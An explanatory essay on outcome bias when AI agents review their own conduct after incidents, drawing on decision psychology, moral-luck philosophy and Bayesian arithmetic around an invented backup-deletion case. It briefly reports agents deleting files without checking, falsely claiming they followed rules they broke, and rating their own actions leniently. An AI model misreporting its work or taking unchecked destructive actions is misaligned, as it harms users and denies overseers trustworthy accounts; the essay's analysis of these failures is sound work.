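# Outcome bias when AI agents review their own conduct after incidents

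## Good results, good conduct and how AI agents review themselves

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing relevant to what the judge already knows about the decision. Suppose a physician recommends an operation that most patients survive. People tend to think worse of the recommendation if the patient dies than if the patient lives, although the physician knew the same things in both cases. Psychologists have studied this bias in people since the 1980s. The problem now arises for AI agents too, because developers ask them to review their own work, explain incidents and write down lessons for later runs. An agent doing this usually knows the outcome, so it can mistake careless work for good work because no harm resulted, or see a blunder in careful work that had bad luck.

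An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. The model proposes an action, the software around it executes the action and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next. Each run leaves a trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent read, did and said. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing such systems, distinguishes the trace from the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end its trace by saying it has booked the flight, but the customer has a seat only if the reservation exists in the airline's database. The result of a run is what happened in the end, both in the database and outside it, including anything due to chance. Conduct is how the agent decided and acted, given what it knew or could have checked at the time.

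To judge an agent's conduct, a reviewer has to work out what information was available to the agent when it acted. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, the classic paper on the subject, divided information into what only the decision maker had, what only the later judge has, and what both share. In the cases they studied, only the judge knew the result. In one experiment, they also told participants that the physician had no way of finding out more. An AI agent usually can find out more, often with a single command such as a file listing or a database query. Decision-time information therefore means what the agent knew before it acted, or could have found out by then with the checks available to it. Skipping an available check counts against the agent, even if the check would have shown that the action was safe.

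### A deleted backup folder

In a hypothetical case, a company's server is running out of disk space, and an engineer tells an agent to free some. The agent finds a large folder of old backups, assumes that a newer copy exists on the company's storage service, and deletes the folder without checking. A newer copy happens to exist, so the disk has room again and no data is lost.

The psychologist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, called a decision a bet, to be judged by "the stakes and the odds". Suppose that nine in ten such folders have a newer copy, and that rebuilding the files in the tenth would take 40 hours. Deleting without a check then carries an expected loss of four hours of work, while checking the storage service takes a few seconds. The deletion was therefore a bad bet, even though it turned out well.

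Two things can vary in this story: whether the agent checks, and whether the files survive.

| Conduct | Good result: the files survive | Bad result: the files are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Sound: the agent finds a newer copy, compares it with the folder, then deletes the folder | The copy stays intact | The storage service loses the copy that night in a fault that nobody could have foreseen (unlucky failure) |
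| Unsound: the agent deletes the folder without looking | A newer copy happens to exist (lucky success) | No newer copy exists |

Within each row, the trace is identical up to the deletion. In the lower row, a check would have shown which of the two cases the agent was in, but the agent didn't make one. So a reviewer who has the full trace and still marks conduct differently in the two cells of a row is basing the difference on the result. When the trace is missing or incomplete, different marks may be justified, because a bad result can then be fair evidence that something went wrong earlier.

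Real agents also sometimes get good results through poor conduct, or bad results despite good conduct. *ClawTrack* (2026) scored agents both on whether they completed a task and on the quality of their process. The correlation between the two scores was 0.466, so an agent that does well on one can still do poorly on the other. One agent earned a perfect task score but a process score of only 0.38, because it ran irrelevant searches for eight turns before finding the answer by chance. A low process score can reflect either a wasteful search like this one or a more serious fault, such as an unchecked deletion. Anthropic gives an example of a bad result without bad conduct from Terminal-Bench, a set of test tasks for agents that work at a command line. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the automatic tests look in one particular place, an agent can do everything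 the task asked and still fail.

### What counts as a near miss

A lucky success is one kind of near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Safety researchers differ on which events count. AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety website of a US health agency, describes a near miss as an event that produced no injury "but only because of chance". The US National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) also counts cases where prevention or mitigation averted the harm. If the agent had tried to delete the folder and a permission rule had blocked the command, the attempt would be a near miss under the National Academies' definition but not under the AHRQ wording, because the rule was there to stop such commands.

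Some papers on agents use "near miss" more narrowly. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that handle customer requests under company rules. For each action that changes data, it identifies the lookup that the rules require first. A run contains a near miss if the final state is correct but neither that lookup nor an equivalent one appears earlier in the trace. In the paper's leading example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says it was made that morning. The rules allow cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels without opening the reservation, but the customer was telling the truth, so the database ends up correct. As in the backup folder example, the good result depended on luck, this time because the customer was honest rather than because a copy existed. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses the same definition.

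*MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for groups of agents that hand work to one another, uses "near miss" differently, for a run in which a restriction was lost before it reached the agent that acts, but that agent has not yet done anything unauthorized. In the invented case, the engineer might have told a coordinating agent to ask before touching any backup. The coordinator passes on the task without that condition, and the agent that does the work happens to delete only temporary files. That agent may have acted well given what it knew, while the coordinator acted unsoundly. Near-miss rates from *MasDrift* and from Rabinovich and colleagues therefore measure different things, and it would be a mistake to compare the numbers.

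### Outcome bias, hindsight bias and leniency

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, once a result is known, that it was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by telling people how a story ended and asking what probability others who did not know the ending would give it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities those others actually gave. Baron and Hershey related hindsight bias to outcome bias by distinguishing two ways a result can affect how someone judges a decision. It can change the judge's estimate of how likely the result was, which then changes the judgment, or it can change the judgment directly while the estimate stays the same. They ruled out the first by stating the probabilities, and their participants still rated the thinking higher after a good outcome. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reran their first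 experiment with 692 people instead of the original 20.

A model is lenient towards itself when it judges an action by a looser standard because the action was its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models often rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier output than when a user presents it. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a panel of models judged traces, including some of their own. Removing each model's vote on its own traces changed only 6 of 318 verdicts, but all 6 moved from safe to misaligned, which is another sign of leniency. A single vote has a limited effect on a panel's score, so the small number of changes is weaker evidence about a model that judges itself alone.

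Each of the three can occur without the others, as the backup folder shows (the figures are again invented).

Outcome bias can affect a reviewer who estimates the risk correctly. Told that one folder in ten had no newer copy, the reviewer puts the risk at 10% whether or not the files survived, but calls the deletion acceptable if they survived and reckless if they did not.

Hindsight bias can distort a reviewer's account of an incident without changing the grade it gives the agent's conduct. Suppose an agent deletes files without checking that a backup copy exists, and the reviewer has to estimate how likely it seemed just before the deletion that the copy was missing, because the trace gives no figure. Knowing that the files are gone, the reviewer says 60%, but it would have said 5% if they had survived. The grade is the same either way, because the reviewer follows a house rule that any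 unchecked deletion is unsound. But the account now describes warning signs that nobody could have seen at the time.

A model can be lenient toward itself even when it doesn't know the result. For example, before anyone has looked for the newer copy, it might call the deletion a small lapse if it made the deletion itself, but a serious one if another agent did.

Outcome bias and leniency mix in practice. After a lucky success, both favour the agent, and a reviewer with both will easily pass the unchecked deletion. After an unlucky failure, outcome bias counts against the agent while leniency still favours it. A self-review might then clear the careful agent out of leniency rather than for its care, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the reviewer judged well.

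Measures to prevent lenient self-review can also introduce outcome bias. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) proposes an outside evaluator for long-running agents that rewards outcomes rather than process. It ignores the agent's own account, does not read the trace, and directly checks databases, version control and other records of what happened. This is a sensible defence against an agent that describes busywork as progress. In the backup folder case, however, the evaluator would find free disk space and an intact copy, and would have no way to detect that the agent never checked.

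### Where an agent looks back

In a self-review, a model assesses a run that it carried out, either in the same session or in a new one. This can happen at the end of a task, after an incident, or when the agent writes a lesson for later runs.

An agent checks its work before handing it over. It often can't know the full result yet, so it relies on a more immediate sign, such as a passing test or freed disk space. In an account of building long-running coding agents, Anthropic reports that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre. Giving the evaluation to a separate agent helped, though early versions of that evaluator would find a real fault and then talk themselves into approving the work anyway. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents keep to a long handbook of rules, found that nearly every failed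 run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, frequently citing the sections it had violated. An agent that wrongly approves its work passes on flawed work with a false assurance that it is sound, while wrongly rejecting sound work leads to unnecessary revision.

A retrospective takes place after an incident, when someone asks the agent what went wrong. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported a case similar to the invented one. Claude, asked to renumber pages, deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. The agent told him: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness." The files were later recovered through Dropbox, a file-storage service. The recovery changed the outcome but had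 no bearing on whether the deletion was careless. That depends on what the agent could see and check before it deleted anything, and an apology to an angry user is poor evidence on that point.

Retrospectives also have a selection problem because, as Baron and Hershey remark, people do not usually investigate decisions that turned out well. The agent that deleted the backup folder without causing harm will probably never face an inquiry. When a retrospective reaches the wrong verdict, the team rewrites a sound procedure or leaves an unsound one running.

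A lesson is a note that an agent writes after a run and reads before later ones. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports an experiment that crosses good and bad decisions with success and failure, much as the table above does, and describes several systems that use lessons. One of them, ReasoningBank, gives the model different writing instructions after a success than after a failure, so the result shapes the lesson before the model considers the decision. After the lucky deletion, an agent might write that old backup folders are safe to remove. After the unlucky one, it might write that comparing copies is not enough and that it should never delete a backup. If it followed that lesson, the disk would fill up again. Every later run that reads a mistaken lesson can repeat the mistake.

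## Theory: what a result can tell a reviewer about conduct

Judging conduct by its result is sometimes reasonable. If a company knows only that an agent's run ended with a customer database wiped, it would be odd to presume that the agent acted well. Baron and Hershey make a similar point about space-shuttle accidents, saying that someone who knows only the outcome can reasonably start from the hypothesis that a bad decision led to it. Outcome bias begins when a reviewer gives the result more weight than it deserves as evidence. The right weight depends mostly on what else the reviewer knows.

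### When a result is evidence

Suppose a nurse leaves a bed rail down and the patient falls out. The nurse could see whether the patient was sleeping quietly or tossing about, but someone who reads a short description of the case doesn't know. The fall makes it more likely that the patient was restless, and so that the nurse ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey accept this inference because the reader is using the result to guess at information only the nurse had. They think judging by results is most useful when the decision maker knew far more than the judge does, especially when the decision maker has a motive to mislead the judge about what they knew.

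Participants in an outcome-bias experiment who know less than the decision maker did may be reasoning well when they give lower marks after a bad result. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when people are right to judge this way, and criticised existing studies for failing to establish that it is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing "if A then B; B; therefore A". Applied to conduct, the fallacy would be to argue that because careless work tends to end badly and this work ended badly, it was probably careless.

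If careless work ends badly more often than careful work, a bad result makes carelessness more probable than it was before, though perhaps still unlikely. A reviewer can reach that conclusion without committing a fallacy, but can't conclude from the bad result alone that the work was careless.

A second legitimate use of results is to estimate a rate that wasn't known beforehand, which Baron and Hershey illustrate with a deck of cards. Drawing from a deck of unknown make-up reveals something about its share of red cards, but drawing with replacement from an ordinary deck reveals nothing new because the share is already known. Similarly, a company that doesn't know how often old backup folders lack a newer copy learns a little about that rate from each deletion. This helps with the next decision, but it doesn't show that the agent behind the first deletion should have known the rate, unless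 the agent could have looked it up. So a lesson may record that a copy turned out to be missing, although the verdict on the agent's conduct should not rest on that.

### How far a result should move a reviewer

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *p* be the share of runs with sound conduct, *a* the chance of a good result after sound conduct, and *b* the chance of a good result after unsound conduct. Of all runs, a share *pa* are sound and end well, and a share (1 − *p*)*b* are unsound and end well. A reviewer who learns only that a run ended well knows that it belongs to one of these two groups, so the probability that it was sound is the first share divided by their total:

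P(sound | good result) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

For a bad result, 1 − *a* and 1 − *b* replace *a* and *b*:

P(sound | bad result) = *p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*))

Suppose that 80% of runs are sound, and that good results follow 95% of sound runs and 85% of unsound ones. These figures are only illustrative; audits of successful runs have produced measured ones. Out of 1,000 runs, they give:

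| Conduct | Good result | Bad result | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Unsound | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

A good result raises the probability of sound conduct only slightly, from 80% to 760/930, or about 82%, because most unsound runs also end well. A bad result lowers it much more, to 40/70, or about 57%, because bad results are three times as common after unsound conduct (15% against 5%). Even so, a run that ended badly was more likely sound than not. A reviewer who condemned every run that ended badly would be wrong about 40 of the 70, and one who approved every run that ended well would approve 170 of the 200 unsound runs.

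The calculation is easier to follow in odds. The odds of sound conduct after learning the result equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the result's probability under sound conduct to its probability under unsound conduct. For a reviewer without the trace, the odds start at 4 to 1. A bad result has a probability of 0.05 under sound conduct and 0.15 under unsound conduct, so it multiplies the odds by one third, which leaves 4 to 3. The calculation is different for a reviewer who has the trace.

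Now suppose the reviewer first reads a trace in which the agent carefully compared the two copies before it deleted the backup folder. The reviewer is 99% sure that the conduct was sound, allowing a 1% chance that the trace leaves out something that would change this judgment. If the same bad result again divides the odds by three, they fall from 99:1 to 33:1, and the probability falls only to about 97%. If the trace instead shows no check and the reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that the conduct was sound, a good result raises that to about 2.2%.

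In both cases the calculation probably gives the result too much weight. It uses the same ratio as when there was no trace, but a detailed trace usually accounts for part of the link between carelessness and harm, which would bring the ratio closer to one. When the reviewer has a complete record of what the agent did and what information it had at the time, the result has no weight.

Real traces have gaps, and the result tells a reviewer more about conduct when the trace is incomplete. A trace may omit what the agent learned in an earlier session, or what a check would have found. A model that reviews its own work in a new session may have only a summary to go on. It is usually better to recover the missing record, for example from the storage service's logs, than to rely on the result. A bad result can also prompt a reviewer to reread the trace and find a warning in a command's output that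 everyone had overlooked. That is a fair use of the result, because the reviewer then bases the verdict on the warning. But a reviewer who rereads only the runs that ended badly will find more faults in them, even if the runs that ended well contain just as many.

Philosophers have reached a similar view of harm as evidence. In *The Case Against Moral Luck*, Enoch and Marmor treat an accident as some evidence of reckless driving, but add that stronger evidence can outweigh it and show that a driver who hit nobody was more reckless than one who hit someone. Levy (2015) goes further in *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*. He describes harm as a proxy for what the person who caused it believed and intended, and argues that using the proxy makes an assessment less accurate once the observer has better evidence of those beliefs and intentions.

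According to Levy, people evolved to rely on the proxy because wrongdoers hide their motives. The habit is automatic, so knowing about it doesn't stop it. Levy admits that this evolutionary explanation is somewhat speculative. If it is right, telling a human reviewer to disregard the result may reduce the bias less than hiding the result would. The explanation gives no direct reason to expect the same of an AI model, which has no such evolutionary history.

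### The runs that nobody reviews

The discussion so far has assumed that the reviewer already has a run to examine. In practice, whether a run gets reviewed often depends on whether harm occurred, and this selection causes problems even for a reviewer with no outcome bias.

A second set of illustrative figures has rarer faults and much rarer harm. Of 1,000 runs, 100 are unsound. Harm follows 2% of the unsound runs and 0.5% of the 900 sound ones, which averages 2 unsound runs and 4.5 sound ones. If the company reviews a run only when harm occurs, it reviews about 6.5 runs, about 69% of them sound (4.5/6.5), and does not review the other 98 unsound runs.

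Harm is a useful signal of unsound conduct here. About 31% of the harmful runs were unsound, compared with 10% of all runs, so a review triggered by harm is three times as likely to find unsound conduct as a review of a random run. But few runs are harmful. Reviewing 100 random runs would find about 10 unsound ones, five times as many as the harm-triggered reviews, though it would require reading about 15 times as many traces.

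A reviewer who takes harm as proof of unsound conduct will fault more than two sound runs for every unsound one. Even if the reviewer judges all 6.5 runs correctly, the 98 unsound runs still go unnoticed, and the agent will presumably keep working the same way. Hiding the result from the reviewer doesn't help, because the result has already determined which traces are reviewed.

Reviewing only the harmful runs can also mislead a team about what works. An unsound run is four times as likely as a sound one to end in harm, but in most of the harmful runs the conduct was sound, so the team might conclude that checking makes little difference. To discover the higher risk, it also has to review some of the harmless runs and find out how many were sound and how many were unsound.

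Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, describes the same effect in everyday blame. When a landlady bribes an inspector to overlook fire-code violations, the public is far more likely to hear about it if the building burns down with tenants inside. Wolf gives two other reasons why people blame harmful acts more. Observers rely on the outcome because carelessness is hard to judge, and harm makes people angry, which strengthens their urge to blame someone. Better records could reduce the guesswork about carelessness, but they wouldn't reduce the public's anger about a fire.

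### Moral luck

The argument so far depends on the assumption that luck should not affect a fair verdict on conduct. Philosophers have disputed that assumption since 1976, when Bernard Williams coined the phrase "moral luck" for cases in which a person's moral standing seems to depend on things outside their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the disputed premise the Control Principle: we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. It follows that two people who differ only in things beyond their control deserve the same assessment. The principle fits many ordinary reactions. For example, someone who steps on your toes no longer seems blameworthy once you learn that another person pushed her.

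*Moral Luck* (Nagel, 1979) collects cases that challenge the principle that people should be judged only for what they control. In one, a truck driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If nothing happens, he will blame himself only slightly, but if a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for a death. His negligence is the same either way, and he has no control over whether the child runs into the road. The law similarly punishes attempted murder less than murder, even when the attempt failed only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet.

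Nagel argues that shock at the result does not explain such reactions, because people can see that their verdict depends on the result before they know what it is. His example is a parent who has left the bath running with a baby in it. Running up the stairs, the parent already knows that if the baby has drowned, they have done something awful, and that if not, they have only been careless.

Nagel still finds the Control Principle compelling, and thinks that this is what makes the problem so hard. People don't control their temperament, the situations they face or the earlier causes of their choices either, so applying the principle strictly shrinks the area of real responsibility to almost nothing, or in his phrase, "an extensionless point". He suspects that the problem has no solution.

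Enoch and Marmor discuss luck in results using two drunken drivers who run a red light, one of whom kills a pedestrian. In their view the two are equally blameworthy, but it can still be right to treat them differently, because punishment, public anger and decisions about who pays also serve other purposes, such as deterrence. Similarly, an investor who loses money on a sound investment did nothing wrong, but she still bears the loss.

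Remorse is harder for them to explain, since most people would think worse of the driver who killed someone if he felt no more remorse than the other driver. They answer by imagining that you have two handles in front of you. You know that pulling one will save a hundred lives and pulling the other will do nothing, without knowing which is which. You can pull only one, you guess wrong, and everybody dies. They think self-reproach would be a mistake in this case, because you plainly could not have done better. They infer that remorse in ordinary accidents comes at least partly from a reasonable doubt about whether one could have done better.

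Wolf also accepts that equal recklessness deserves equal blame, but finds that view incomplete. She compares two drivers with neglected brakes, one of whom kills a child. We would be appalled if that driver only booked a brake inspection and slept well, and we would worry about the other driver, who hit nobody, if he had nightmares about it. Yet the first driver's friends would be right to console him by saying that his fault was small and that luck played a large part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wolf explains these reactions by appealing to an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what justice requires.

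Others defend moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Michael Moore, who argues that people resent wrongdoers more when they cause harm, and feel guiltier when they cause harm themselves, because those who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Robert Hartman compares three would-be murderers. The first sneezes and never pulls the trigger, the second fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and the third hits the target. Hartman holds that the first is less to blame than the second, although only luck separates them. If luck can affect blame there, he sees no good reason why it couldn't also do so between the second and third. Opponents reply that the first is just as guilty as the second, and the argument then depends on which intuition one shares.

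### Wrongness, blame and repair

A reviewer of agent runs doesn't need to settle that disagreement. In the standard cases, philosophers stipulate that both people acted equally badly and then ask what follows about blame. The reviewer has to find out how badly each agent acted. Moore and Enoch could read the traces of two unchecked deletions, one harmless and one ruinous, and agree that both agents skipped the same check. They would disagree only about what, if anything, the difference in results adds to the blame.

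Decisions under uncertainty are a more serious challenge, because the result may seem to settle whether the decision was justified at all. Nagel mentions the Decembrists, the Russian officers who rose against the tsar in 1825. They would have been heroes if they had won, but they failed and so bore some responsibility for the terrible punishment of the troops who followed them. Williams describes a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family for his art, a choice that only success could justify.

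But Nagel grants that we can also judge such a choice by what the person could have known at the time, and only that judgment helps someone who still has to choose. Baron and Hershey note that an outcome can't by itself improve a decision unless the decision maker is clairvoyant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises David Enoch's argument about a basketball coach who picks a player for the last shot of a tied game. We can judge whether she chose well without knowing whether the ball went in, and Enoch argues that how well she chose predicts her later decisions better than the score does. That is a strong reason to judge an agent's choice rather than its result when the agent will do similar work again.

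A review can ask whether an action was wrong, how much blame someone deserves for it, or who has to repair the damage, and the result bears differently on each question. Experiments suggest that people already separate these questions to some extent. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the psychology literature, describes a study by Fiery Cushman about a woman welding metal in a sculpture class. Versions of the story varied whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she thought the welding would do so, and whether it did. Judgments of wrongness depended on what she wanted and believed, and were essentially unaffected by whether her partner was burned. Judgments of blame depended on all three.

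*Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* reports a similar order, with judgments of wrongness the least sensitive to outcomes. Outcomes affected blame when each participant saw one version of a case, but only about half as much when the same participants saw both. They affected punishment under either design. The result may therefore influence reviewers more when a review form has them rate how much an agent is to blame than when it has them judge whether the action was wrong given what the agent knew.

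Repair rightly depends on the result. Zipursky notes in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck* that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, makes a negligent driver liable for hurting someone but not for the same negligence when nobody gets hurt, because there is then no injury to compensate. After the unlucky failure with the backup folder, by contrast, someone has to rebuild the files even though the agent did nothing wrong.

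A review of conduct has to judge whether the action was wrong, meaning unsound given the information the agent had when it acted. It needn't settle whether an AI model can deserve blame. If the review also grades how serious a lapse was, Levy's advice about people applies, which is to consider the likely consequences and ignore the actual ones. For the unchecked deletion, that means considering the expected loss of four hours' work, whether or not the files survived.

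## Experiments on people who judge decisions after the result

The result of a decision should not affect how people rate it if they know everything the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey designed their five experiments to meet that condition. They told participants the odds and the outcome in each case, and compared ratings of the same decision after good and bad outcomes.

### Surgery and gambles

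In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions. One concerned a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to operate. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. Participants rated the decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with a reminder in the instructions to judge "the quality of thinking that went into it". Each participant rated both versions, which were placed as far apart in the questionnaire as possible.

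Participants rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, where 1 means that the decision was correct but the opposite would also have been reasonable, and 0 means that the two were equally good. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. Participants rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, lower in 9%, and the same in 46%. Many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer, so the gap might have been wider if each person had seen only one version.

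The experimenters asked the last eight participants whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but all seven gave higher ratings after good results. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, yet their ratings after good and bad results differed by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

One possible explanation for outcome bias is attention. A death on the operating table makes the risk of death stand out, although the risk was the same before anyone operated. To test this, Baron and Hershey asked 41 people to rate the decisions and the importance of each argument for and against them. After a success, participants gave more weight to the arguments in favour when a physician had decided on surgery, but not when the patient had decided or in cases about whether to run a test. The researchers could not explain the difference. Outcome bias appeared in all three kinds of case,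 so attention explains at most part of it.

The third experiment used decisions about money instead of surgery. In one case, a man can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Across four such pairs of cases, ratings were about 10 points higher after a win than after a loss.

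Even the result of a gamble the man had declined affected ratings of his decision. When he took the certain $200, the average rating was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. People who review an incident also often know what the rejected option would have led to.

### Were the participants reasoning sensibly?

A result can be fair evidence about conduct when the decision maker knew things that the judge doesn't. A participant who rated the physician lower after a death might have suspected that the physician had overlooked something about the patient. Participants had little reason for such suspicion in the gambles, because they were told in the instructions that a fair roulette wheel determined every result and that the man knew nothing relevant beyond what they had read.

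The fourth experiment addressed the same problem for physicians. The instructions said that the physician had no further relevant information, that nobody could discover any more, and that other hospital staff carried out the operation, so a death would not suggest that the physician had operated badly. Baron and Hershey also excluded the ratings of anyone who said afterwards that results should count. Among the remaining 29 people, good results still raised the rating of the decision by 2.9 points on the 60-point scale.

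The participants also predicted how competent the physician would be in future, as if to help patients choose a doctor. Good results raised these predictions by only 3.4 points out of 100, and in 62% of the comparisons participants made the same prediction whether the result was good or bad.

The results of the fifth experiment are the hardest to explain as sensible inference. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to each imagine a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for the two of them. A red card would win each player $20, and a black card would win nothing. One deck was ordinary, and both players had checked that half its cards were red. The other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards.

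In half the questionnaires, the classmate drew first from the mystery deck, put the card back, and then switched to the ordinary deck. If the first card was red, the mystery deck probably held more red cards than black, so switching was a mistake, whereas switching after a black card was sensible. The classmate who lost had therefore made a better decision than the one who won, and a participant who reasoned carefully should have trusted the loser more.

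Each student said how willing they were to let the classmate choose again, both before and after reading what had happened. Of the 29 who read that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. About half of each group didn't change their answer.

Baron and Hershey do not rule out that judges may disbelieve what an experimenter tells them about what the decision maker knew. If the judges have no good reason for disbelief, though, their judgment would still be biased.

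### The replication

A sample of 20 students gives only a rough estimate of the bias's size. Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues therefore reran part of the first experiment, registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance, and reported the results in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They kept only the bypass operation, with either the physician or the patient making the decision, and showed each of their 692 online participants a single version. A participant who read that the man had died never saw the version in which he lived, which is closer to how people encounter decisions in ordinary life.

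| Who decided | Original: success / failure | Original effect size (*d*) | Replication: success / failure | Replication effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.85 / −0.05 | 0.53 | 1.81 / 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.00 / 0.75 | 0.21 | 1.76 / 0.90 | 0.77 |

The effect size *d* is the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. The replication leaves little doubt that the bias exists in this scenario, but it is less clear why the gap grew. It may have grown because participants could no longer repeat an earlier answer. But Aiyer and colleagues had also added comprehension questions, one of which asked whether the operation had succeeded. Answering it just before the rating may have made the result more prominent, or led people to think that the experimenters wanted them to use it. The average rating after a failure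 was still above zero, so most participants who learned of a death apparently judged the decision less favorably without concluding that it was wrong.

The gap was wider when a physician made the decision than when a patient did. Some participants may have assumed that the physician knew more than the 8% risk given in the scenario, which didn't rule this out. Others objected to a physician making the choice. When participants explained their ratings, 29 of those who read about a physician's failed operation raised ethical concerns, compared with 16 who read about a physician's success and 3 across the two patient versions. The patient versions are therefore a cleaner test of outcome bias, and the gap in them was still *d* = 0.77.

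The two samples differed most over whether results should count. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked had said no. The online participants answered the same question on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the averages in the four groups ranged from 4.13 to 4.49. Only 44 people chose 1 or 2, and they also showed the bias. They rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure, although the size of that gap is uncertain with so few people (*d* = 0.64, 95% interval 0.21 to 1.08).

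So most of these participants were not breaking a rule they accepted. Perhaps some took "the outcome" to mean the possible outcomes, which any decision maker should weigh. But if the participants meant what they seemed to say, an organisation can't assume its reviewers already agree that a death is irrelevant to whether operating was a reasonable risk. The organisation has to tell them that it is irrelevant and explain why.

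### Knowing the ending changes which facts matter

Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments on hindsight bias showed how knowing a result distorts a judge's sense of what was likely. Participants read accounts of events with several possible endings, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who knew an ending overestimated how probable it had seemed to people who did not know it. Baron and Hershey's experiments could not show this distortion because they stated the probabilities.

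As Baron and Hershey note, the inference objection does not apply here. Participants were predicting the answers of people who had exactly the same text, so the ending could not reveal any hidden knowledge.

Fischhoff also asked participants how relevant each item in the account was, and their answers depended on the ending they had been given. This may be the more important finding for incident investigators, because one who knows that the files are gone will probably pick out different lines of a record from one who knows that they survived. Asking afterwards what the decision maker should have noticed doesn't undo that selection.

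Hindsight bias, which makes harm look more foreseeable after a bad result, probably doesn't fully explain why people judge decisions by results. People did so even in the experiments with gambles and stated surgical risks, where they were told the probabilities. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch examined both biases together in *Looking back on the London Olympics* and found that they independently affected how people evaluated decisions. A procedure that fixes the probabilities, such as having reviewers write down the risk before they learn the result, may therefore leave outcome bias in place.

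### Doctors who judge other doctors

Experts might do better than students and online volunteers, who have no training in reviewing surgery. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. They made a copy of each case that changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent or the other way round.

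Caplan and colleagues drew their cases from a long-running study of closed malpractice claims. That study depended on independent reviewers to judge when care had been substandard, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. AHRQ PSNet's summary of the experiment reports that reviewers were about 30% more likely to call care substandard when the injury was severe. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, but either would change the verdict in many cases.

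In a more recent experiment, in June 2023, 62 doctors who supervise trainee general practitioners at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam scored trainees' diagnostic decisions in six written cases with ambiguous diagnoses. The versions of each case differed only in the last sentence, which gave the patient's outcome. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* reports average scores of 6.26 out of 10 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones. Scores of 5 and below meant insufficient performance, so the average was a modest pass after good outcomes and close to a fail after bad ones.

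The supervisors also wrote more criticism after bad outcomes, 2.35 negative points per case against 1.80, but most of their feedback was about the trainee's process. A review can therefore discuss only process and still be harsher because the result was bad, and someone who read only the comments could not easily tell. This is a reason to be cautious about review forms that simply ask for comments on "how the decision was made".

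In both experiments, a participant could sensibly infer something about the decision from its result. A supervisor might suspect that the trainee missed something in the patient's appearance that the written case omits, and an anaesthetist might suspect the same when an injury is permanent. But Caplan and colleagues had invented the outcome in half of the versions, so the injury in those versions was not evidence about the care. A reviewer who inferred carelessness from it would have been mistaken, even if that inference is reasonable elsewhere.

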